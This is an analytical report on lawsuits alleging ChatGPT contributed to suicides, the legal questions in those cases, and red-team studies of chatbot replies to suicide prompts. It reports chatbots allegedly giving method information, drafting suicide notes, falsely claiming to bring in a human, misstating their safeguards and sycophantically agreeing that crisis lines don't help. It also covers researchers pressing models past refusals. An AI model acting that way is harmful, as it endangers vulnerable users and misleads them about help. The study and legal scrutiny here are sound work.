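OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. They added that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help.

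The complaint supports part of this, quoting Raine as telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history makes it less plausible that ChatGPT was the sole cause, but it also put him among the users for whom a bad reply was most dangerous. The point about ignored cries for help is harder to assess because it rests on what he told ChatGPT, which was allegedly encouraging him to believe that his mother was ignoring them.

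OpenAI also blames misuse. Its terms prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and warn users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accuses Raine of disguising his intentions to get around the safeguards. Whatever its legal force, this argument is a weak defence of ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI expected suicidal people to use ChatGPT and had written model answers for them. Users who break the terms still need the product's own safeguards to protect them.

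OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The objection is fair, since a few excerpts cannot show how ChatGPT usually replied, and context could change the meaning of an ambiguous reply. But it is much harder to think of context that would make it safe to offer a suicidal 16-year-old help with a suicide note.

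Edelson called the filing disturbing. He told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" and had not explained ChatGPT's replies in Raine's last hours. The family's accounts of the referrals are not fully consistent. The Independent reports that ChatGPT sent hotline information and that Raine's parents say he bypassed the warnings. But according to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, his father testified that ChatGPT did not refer his son to 988. In the complaint, the family acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources.

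### Why a hundred referrals were not enough

OpenAI's count of referrals and the family's account of harmful replies can both be accurate. A language model generates each reply separately, so one safe reply does not guarantee that the next will be safe. If 95% of the replies to the 377 flagged messages had been safe, about 19 would still have been unsafe, and one answer about methods can cancel the benefit of many referrals.

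On March 27, after Raine's third suicide attempt, ChatGPT warned him of the danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, it allegedly advised him against confiding in his mother. The second reply would not reduce OpenAI's count, which would include the first if the company counts medical advice.

A referral also leaves the next step to the user. Raine had said he had reached out to people and been ignored, so another suggestion to reach out may have meant little to him. A counsellor would have asked whom he had told and what he had said, and might have offered to help him try again.

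On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which helps to explain ChatGPT's mixed replies. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly provides a hotline number when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its rules. This closely resembles the family's account, but OpenAI did not name Raine and gave no figures for how often such breakdowns happened.

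OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity. The 0% score for Raine's last photograph, if accurate, is an extreme case. The complaint cites OpenAI's documentation for an accuracy of up to 99.8% in detecting self-harm content, but that figure offers little reassurance about a photograph that is alarming mainly because of the conversation around it. ChatGPT had that conversation as context and told Raine that it knew what he was asking.

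A more sensitive classifier alone would not have been enough. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Raine, despite 377 flags. OpenAI could have used those flags to withhold a reply, switch to a stricter model, alert a parent or bring in a human reviewer. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review for users who planned to harm others. It described no equivalent review for self-harm cases, and for privacy reasons it was not referring them to the police.

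Human review calls for caution, partly because of the number of people involved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.35 million people a week. A false alarm that brings police to someone's home can also do harm. But withholding method information from an account with repeated flags needs no reviewer and reveals nothing about the user to anyone.

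The complaint points out that ChatGPT reliably refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and argues that OpenAI could have ended conversations about suicide in the same way. The comparison better supports refusing to give method information than ending whole conversations. Ending the chat could have left Raine alone at 4:30 in the morning. A suicidal user needs a refusal that lets them keep talking, as ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce a book does.

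### Testing and rules for GPT-4o

The family also alleges that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o. They say that Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, the day before Google was due to present its own model, that he overruled staff who wanted more time for safety tests, and that the company compressed months of planned testing into a week. These claims draw on press reports and public remarks by employees, and have not been proved in court. The remark that testing was "squeezed" came from the team that evaluates catastrophic risks, so it does not show that OpenAI cut its tests of replies to suicidal users. OpenAI also had four months after the launch to find the problem before Raine began using ChatGPT regularly, and seven more before his death.

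The allegation about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o is stronger than the allegation about how quickly it did so. According to the complaint, OpenAI's published results for GPT-5, the next model, show that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in multi-turn tests, which use whole conversations. The two tests probably differed in more than length, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a company that relied on the single-prompt score would have thought its safeguards were nearly perfect. OpenAI has since reported reliability above 95% in long conversations for an updated GPT-5, according to The Decoder.

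In a *First Amended Complaint* filed on October 22, 2025, the family added the allegation that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The family reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording is narrower, because someone who discloses suicidal thoughts is not necessarily asking for such content.

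Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published its *Model Spec* (2024), a description of how its models should behave. It instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health, and also not to encourage or enable self-harm. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was among the rules that nobody may override, while the instruction to stay in the conversation was among the defaults. The lawyers' news alert reverses this order, presenting the instruction to stay as primary. OpenAI stated in the document that it had not yet used the *Model Spec* in that form, although parts came from existing training guidance, so it is uncertain how much it influenced the model that Raine used.

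The second change came two months before his death. The family argues that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) downgraded the ban by leaving self-harm off a list of prohibited content and placing it under a heading about taking extra care. But the ban kept the document's highest level of authority, while the instruction never to quit the conversation had a lower one. The example under the ban shows the model refusing a question about methods.

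A trained helper can follow both instructions, which Edelson calls contradictory, by continuing to talk to someone while refusing to discuss methods. Prevention guidance recommends roughly this. But it is harder to teach a model than a flat refusal, and the harm from getting it half right is greater. The family also objects that the rules forbade the model to ask about a user's intent, which is partly right. The 2025 document forbade such questions when the model was deciding whether to refuse help with illicit behaviour. If the model also applied that rule to suicide, it would have skipped the first step of prevention, which is to ask about intent.

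In their news alert, the lawyers link the February change to Raine's rising use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April. The timing suggests a connection but is weak evidence for one, because his condition was worsening over the same months and publishing a new document doesn't necessarily mean the model changed.

Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the family first accused OpenAI of reckless indifference and now alleges intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. To succeed, their lawyers must prove that the company knew of the risks and disregarded them. OpenAI's statement of August 26 helps them only in part, because the company wrote that it had learned "over time" about safeguards failing in long conversations, without saying when. A California court has since coordinated several cases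 about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding.

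## Other deaths linked to ChatGPT, and the court cases

The Raines' suit is now one of 33 against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Relatives of people who died by suicide brought many of the suits. Other plaintiffs are users who survived and say ChatGPT fed their delusions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) describes families waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

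### Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking: human help that never came

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just finished a master's degree in Texas, died by suicide on July 25, 2025. His parents sued in Los Angeles on November 6. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. CNN's reporters read almost 70 pages of messages from his last hours, so people outside the lawsuit have checked at least some of the record. Shamblin made clear that he was about to end his life, but ChatGPT took more than four hours to give him a helpline number.

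During that conversation, ChatGPT told Shamblin that it was letting a human take over, although it had no way to do so. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it could not and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very serious. The most likely explanation is that language models are likely to write an offer to bring in a trained person during a crisis conversation, whether or not the app has that function.

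A handoff, in which the system connects the user to a person, is the most active kind of crisis referral. Falsely claiming to make one may be worse than not offering one, because a user who expects a counsellor to join the chat has less reason to call one. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. It added that it had updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to recognise distress better and guide people towards support.

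Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in August 2025. According to his mother's suit, he asked ChatGPT what would lead OpenAI to report a user to the police, and it answered that this was rare but could happen if someone described imminent and specific plans. She alleges that he then described such plans for hours and that nobody came. Later that month OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the complaint quotes the exchange accurately, ChatGPT misinformed him about its safeguards, and he may have been hoping that someone would stop him.

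### Sophie Rottenberg: good advice and an edited note

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Five months later, her parents found that she had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she had set up to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in an essay for the New York Times in August 2025. The family has not sued, and the evidence consists of the parts of the chat log that Reiley selected.

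Much of what ChatGPT wrote was sensible. It urged Rottenberg to seek professional help and tell someone she trusted, and it suggested everyday ways of coping. She was already seeing a human therapist, but hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. Reiley argues that the chatbot made this hiding easier, because Rottenberg could tell it her worst thoughts without anything happening as a result. A therapist who heard the same things would have had to consider a safety plan or a hospital admission. Reiley does not claim that the chatbot killed her daughter.

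Rottenberg also asked ChatGPT to improve her suicide note so that it would hurt her parents less, and it did. Her parents had felt that the note did not sound like her before they knew why. ChatGPT edited the note at her request, whereas it allegedly offered to help Adam Raine with a note without being asked. It had been advising Rottenberg about her suicidal thoughts for months, so it had enough information to recognise the danger. It still treated the note as an ordinary piece of writing, despite having given her good replies for weeks.

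### Alice Carrier: a chatbot that agreed about helplines

Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 24. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI on June 11, 2026. According to her account in The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), Alice began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and games consoles. The following year she started asking it about suicidal thoughts and suicide methods, and at first it told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services.

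Her mother alleges that this changed as OpenAI made ChatGPT sound more human, and that it began writing like a friend or therapist, criticising Carrier's partner and encouraging her to keep chatting. When Carrier disclosed a suicide attempt, it suggested a crisis line again. She answered that crisis lines did not help, and ChatGPT allegedly agreed. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* also alleges that it gave her method information.

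The exchange about crisis lines shows how sycophancy can undo a referral. Many people have had a bad call with a helpline, and a counsellor who heard about one would ask what went wrong and look for someone else to contact. By agreeing, ChatGPT would have removed one of the few alternatives to itself. The lawsuit's account is not entirely one-sided, since it includes at least two occasions when ChatGPT suggested a crisis line.

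Kristie Carrier says that her daughter mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review or ended them. She wants a court to order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically and to display warnings. Neither her request nor the Raines' similar argument accounts for the danger of leaving a suicidal user alone. OpenAI replied that the version of ChatGPT involved is no longer available and that it has kept improving its responses with advice from mental health experts.

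### Mathias Habib: philosophy and a 15-year-old

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. OpenAI can't give the same answer about his death, because it had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months earlier. His father, Charbel Habib, sued in October 2026. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and his family saw no reason to worry.

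According to the suit, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly acted as a mentor, raised dark existential ideas that he had not asked about and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count is weak evidence, because any long discussion of ancient ethics would use both words often. Only the full transcripts can show whether ChatGPT or Mathias introduced the darker ideas.

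The allegations about his last weeks are more serious. The suit claims that in late March Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. On April 22, it allegedly helped him, at his request, to schedule social media posts to appear after his death. A request that mentions the user's own coming death is easier for a classifier to distinguish from homework than philosophical gloom is, and helping with it is much like helping with a suicide note.

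Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias was a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems, and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If this is correct, it rules out some of the usual alternative explanations. But teenagers often hide suicidal thoughts from their parents, and police can't easily diagnose depression after a death.

### A comparable suit against Google

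The strongest comparable case against Google concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued in federal court in California in March 2026. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, presented itself as his son's sentient wife, drew him into a delusion over several weeks and encouraged his suicide as part of that delusion. The complaint also describes help with a suicide note, alleging that Gemini advised him on what to write in letters to his parents.

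Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. OpenAI makes the same defence in Raine's case, and the defence has the same weakness in both cases. The allegations also suggest that the problem is not limited to GPT-4o or to one company's training.

### One judge for 33 suits

California's courts can assign suits from different counties to one judge when the suits involve the same questions. This procedure is called a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, and the one for the ChatGPT suits is number 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The judge oversees the exchange of evidence and decides shared legal disputes once. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own lawsuit and must prove its own case.

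In November 2025, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs petitioned for eight suits, including the Raines', to be coordinated. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight were over the deaths of Raine, Shamblin, Enneking, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey and 48-year-old Joseph Ceccanti. The lawyers argued that the suits involved the same product, defendants and expected defences, and that separate judges might make inconsistent rulings.

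Judge Stephen Murphy agreed that the cases should be coordinated on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). By then four more suits had been filed, bringing the total to twelve. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her before dying by suicide. One likely reason for their opposition is delay, since the order paused all the cases until a new judge took over, and the Raines' case was the oldest.

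That judge is Ethan Schulman. The number of suits has grown quickly, from 18 in June to about two dozen in July and 33 in December. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman at a July 24 hearing to expect 50 or more. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, is now also a defendant. This growth is a poor guide to how common the harm is, because it depends partly on how many families hear about the litigation and find a lawyer.

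In August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six, and warned that he would replace them if they could not cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither his order nor Murphy's sets a trial date or decides whether any of the claims is sound. Swift expects the litigation to last years.

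The coordination also covers only California's state courts. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a related suit over a murder-suicide. State and federal judges may therefore answer the same questions differently.

### Product, service and defect

Under strict product liability, the families would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but this rule applies only if ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees that it is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to show what a reasonable company would have done differently.

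*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, points out that courts have usually viewed software as a service. That tradition favours OpenAI. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook, reasoning that a platform that connects its users is more like a service than a product. Later that year a federal judge in California declined to classify whole social media platforms and instead asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product. Judge Conway also looked at particular features in Garcia's suit against Character.AI.

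The petition for coordination suits this second approach. It lists ChatGPT's lasting memory, humanlike mannerisms, tendency to affirm the user's emotions, habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability. Memory fits the approach better than sycophancy does because it is a distinct function that OpenAI can switch off. Sycophancy affects everything the model writes, so it is much harder to isolate as a part.

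California law offers two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is what the Raines argue. Or a plaintiff can show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Juries weighing risks and benefits usually consider whether a safer design was feasible, which is hard to judge for a language model. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. OpenAI could use this to argue that nobody designed the harmful reply.

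This difficulty mostly doesn't apply to the parts of ChatGPT outside the model. People at OpenAI decided what would happen when a classifier flagged a message, whether memory was on by default and whether repeated flags would lead to stricter treatment. A plaintiff can propose an alternative to each of these decisions without explaining why ChatGPT wrote what it did. The families' lawyers can now request OpenAI's internal documents, which may show whether its staff had considered such alternatives.

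### Warnings, duty and the crime of aiding suicide

The families also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users about psychological dependence. OpenAI can point to its terms of use, which it stressed in its answer to the Raines bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). But that rule doesn't warn users that they may become dependent on ChatGPT.

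The families must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. Charbel Habib says his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk, and a warning might also have alerted the parents. The argument is harder to make for an adult who turned to ChatGPT gradually and found it comforting.

Negligence requires a duty of care, and California has limited the duty to prevent suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those pastors, but the pastors did not sell a product to millions of people, and the families complain less about missing referrals than about replies that allegedly made matters worse.

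Four of the eight suits in the petition use criminal law to argue negligence. If a defendant breaks a law meant to protect people like the victim, a civil court can presume that the defendant was negligent. Section 401 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the November suits also allege involuntary manslaughter.

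The obstacle is the word "deliberately" in section 401. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The judges read section 401 as covering direct help with a specific suicide, which a recording for the general public did not give. ChatGPT's alleged replies come much closer to direct help, because they answered one person about a suicide that person was preparing. But ChatGPT is not a person and cannot commit a crime, so the families must point to a deliberate act by OpenAI or its staff. Nobody has alleged that an employee read these conversations and chose to let them continue.

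### Causation

OpenAI's main factual defence to the Raines is that ChatGPT did not cause their son's death. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, so the families can prove causation even if depression, loss or other things also contributed. But courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which means that an earlier wrong did not legally cause the death. That reasoning is less persuasive when the danger was foreseeable, as it is when a user has said they intend to die.

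The evidence will differ between families. Raine had described suicidal thoughts that began long before he used ChatGPT, while Habib had no known history. Such a history does not defeat a claim, but it gives OpenAI another explanation to offer a jury. Similar replies across 33 suits could help prove that ChatGPT had a defect, but not what would have happened to any one user without that defect.

### Section 230 and free speech

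Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people can rarely sue a social network over a stranger's post. Lawler reports that OpenAI invoked Section 230 against the Raines.

The argument for applying Section 230 to a chatbot is that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's own words. This seems weak, because the law does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the information, and no third party wrote the sentences that Raine or Carrier received. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the section does not apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," according to Semafor. His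 remark does not bind the company in court, but its opponents will quote it.

The First Amendment may be a better defence. Judge Conway provisionally refused to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but that decision does not bind judges in California. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that people who create works should not face juries over harm involving a tiny fraction of their audience. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, answers that the Constitution does not protect all speech and some states make it a crime to tell someone to die by suicide.

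### The states' suits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general accuses the company of, among other things, offering children guidance on self-harm and addicting young users. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as deception. The states say OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot was promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it.

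To win a deception claim, a state generally has to prove that a company misled consumers. It doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations may therefore matter a good deal, depending on what the company had told parents before then.

The eight states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. This claim is harder to prove because sycophancy can arise from the ratings used in training without anyone intending to make users dependent. To show intent, the states would need evidence that OpenAI knew how this training affected vulnerable users and kept the resulting behavior because it held their attention.

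## Tests with single questions: method information and notes on request

To estimate how often a chatbot gives a dangerous reply, which the chat logs from these cases cannot show, researchers can ask a chatbot the same question many times and count the replies that fail. The best-known tests date from 2025, and they differ on what counts as failing.

### Three invented 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants stricter regulation of technology companies, published *Fake Friend* in August 2025. Its researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds: one depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. For each, they put 20 prepared prompts to GPT-4o in conversations of up to two hours. They pressed ChatGPT when it refused, and accepted its offers of more help if these seemed likely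 to lead to something harmful.

The depressed girl's account received its first harmful reply within two minutes, a suicide plan after 65 minutes and suicide notes after 72. By then the conversation contained an hour of questions about self-harm and suicide, which should have made a request for a note alarming. The plan and the notes came from the unscripted part of the conversation, in which the researchers were looking for failures. The result shows that ChatGPT could write a suicide note for a child's account, but not how often it would.

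CCDH's main statistic comes from a separate test. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets programmers send text to a model without using the ChatGPT app. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful, or 53%. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the helpline Crisis Text Line. These replies did not come from the teenagers' accounts, and almost none of the prompts stated an age. None of the prompts asked for a suicide note, so the 53% does not measure responses to such requests.

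The prompts also vary widely, from direct requests for method information to questions about which foods relieve stress or whether steroids make people taller. A reply counted as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it carried a warning. CCDH's own staff judged the replies, with a second researcher checking the judgements and a third helping to settle disagreements. This is a sensible procedure, but people outside a campaign group might have judged some replies differently.

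Whether a reply was harmful depended mostly on the prompt. Through the API, 24 of the 60 prompts never produced a harmful reply, and the other 36 produced one 89% of the time. Repeating the prompts therefore added less information than new prompts would have, and the effective sample size is closer to 60 than to 1,200. Another 60 prompts on the same subjects could plausibly have given a harmful-reply rate between 40% and 66%.

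ChatGPT gave harmful replies to 45 of the 60 prompts in the app and 36 through the API, even though the researchers sent each prompt to the API 20 times. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. A simpler explanation is that, in the app, the researchers pressed ChatGPT after it refused, and it was replying in the middle of a long conversation.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

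OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. To compare it with GPT-4o, CCDH sent each model 120 prompts on the same subjects and published the results in *The Illusion of AI Safety* on October 14, 2025. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-4o gave 52 harmful replies (43%) and GPT-5 gave 63 (53%).

A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If the two models were equally likely to give a harmful reply, a difference of 11 or more harmful replies in either direction would occur about 16% of the time (z = 1.42, p = 0.16 in a two-proportion test). The 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-5 doing 3 percentage points better to doing 22 points worse.

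The calculation assumes that all 240 replies are independent, and they probably are not. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reused CCDH's prompts and describes a set of 30, which suggests that the 120 included repeats or variants. If every version of a prompt got the same kind of reply, the replies would amount to only 30 independent answers per model, and p would rise to about 0.48. But both models received the same prompts, so a test that compared them prompt by prompt could be more sensitive. Again treating the prompts as independent, the difference would be significant if the models' results differed on no more than 25 of the 120 prompts, but the totals alone don't show on how many they differed.

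GPT-4o's score also fell from 53% in CCDH's first study to 43% in its second. Changing the prompts, and perhaps the model version, therefore affected the score about as much as switching to GPT-5 did.

The models differed far more in how they ended their replies. Quinn reports that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time and GPT-4o 9% of the time, a difference much too large to be chance. CCDH accuses OpenAI of trading safety for user retention. However, an invitation to continue can be an offer to help someone decide whom to call or an offer to extend a harmful answer, and only the second kind supports the accusation.

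These percentages also vary widely. In *Fake Friend*, 297 of GPT-4o's 1,200 replies (25%) were both harmful and followed by a suggestion to go further. Even counting only these harmful replies, the rate is well above the 9% in the later study. Stamatis and colleagues found follow-up suggestions in 20% of GPT-5's first replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm, but in 88% after a second message pressed for an answer.

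CCDH also asked both models for a fictional suicide note. GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote it, according to Landymore in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. One example is little evidence of how often GPT-5 would agree. A novelist might make such a request, but a suicidal user could copy a fictional note as easily as any other. Asking first whether the user was thinking of suicide would delay the novelist by only a few seconds.

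OpenAI and CCDH disagree about whether the new training made GPT-5 safer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write safe completions, which leave out the unsafe part of what a user requests and help with the rest. OpenAI reports that this substantially improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training a model to refuse. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH concluded that safe completions prevent unsafe replies less well than refusals do, and urged EU regulators to intervene. CCDH's comparison cannot establish that safe completions are less effective, because the two models it compared differ in much besides this part of their training.

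OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, eleven days before the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published its comparison. OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It set those standards itself and used language models to grade the replies in the safety tests it published with the update. CCDH has since complained, in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, that it sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content and received one response.

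### Questions that clinicians ranked by risk

Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 psychiatrists and psychologists score each from 1 to 5 for the danger of answering it directly. This meant the researchers didn't have to decide whether each reply was harmful. The lowest-risk questions were about statistics or policy, and the highest-risk ones were about how to make an attempt more likely to be fatal.

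According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the team put each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, collecting 9,000 replies in total. The team counted a reply as direct if it gave the requested information, and as indirect if it declined or only referred the user elsewhere. The models were already old when the study appeared on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI.

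None of the three chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. They were much less consistent at the risk levels in between. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions but only 73% of low-risk ones. It often failed to answer when asked for the best online resources for a person with suicidal thoughts. PsyPost reports that some of its referrals gave an outdated hotline number. Gemini answered far fewer questions than the others at every level, including harmless ones.

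Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found the same weakness at intermediate risk in other studies. In the RAND data, the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. With only 30 questions, the analysis could have missed a real difference, but ChatGPT's figures are still hard to defend, because a chatbot that separates risky questions from safe ones should not answer the risky ones more often.

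### The same questions on newer models

In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues ran both the RAND and CCDH questions on newer models, 100 times each. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, and the company partly funded the research of a fifth. The researchers compared Ash with six general-purpose models, all through an API and without the safeguards of the finished products. Language models judged the replies. The last two columns of the table cover CCDH's prompts about suicide and self-harm, first as written and then after a second message that pressed for an answer.

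| Model | Direct answers, very high risk | Direct answers, high risk | Direct answers, very low risk | Harmful replies, first message | Harmful replies, after pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 33.6% | 100% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.7% | 78.8% | 100% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 52.5% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
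| Kimi K2 | 0% | 2.4% | 63.0% | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| Ash | 0.2% | 0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure of risk, though nearly all of its direct answers at the highest risk level came from one question. Across all three of CCDH's subjects, GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 20% of first messages, well below the 53% CCDH reported. Differences in judges, settings and follow-up messages could all contribute to that gap.

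Ash's low rate of harmful replies is less impressive because it also answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it gave a direct answer in 25% of runs, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash may be avoiding questions indiscriminately. A company with a cautious product benefits from a test that rewards caution, so people who don't sell a chatbot need to repeat the test.

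The same researchers found that all these models passed two other published tests almost perfectly, one of openly dangerous requests and one of deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. According to Zuromski and colleagues, researchers at Northeastern University made such attempts on earlier models in 2025 and defeated the safeguards of most of them.

### The model and the app around it

RAND researchers repeated their own study in March 2026 with five newer chatbots, this time sending every question 100 times through the API and 100 times through the consumer app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 30,000 replies. At the highest risk level, 24.8% of API replies were direct, compared with 4.6% of app replies. Adding up the results for each question shows how much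 the companies differ.

| Chatbot | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
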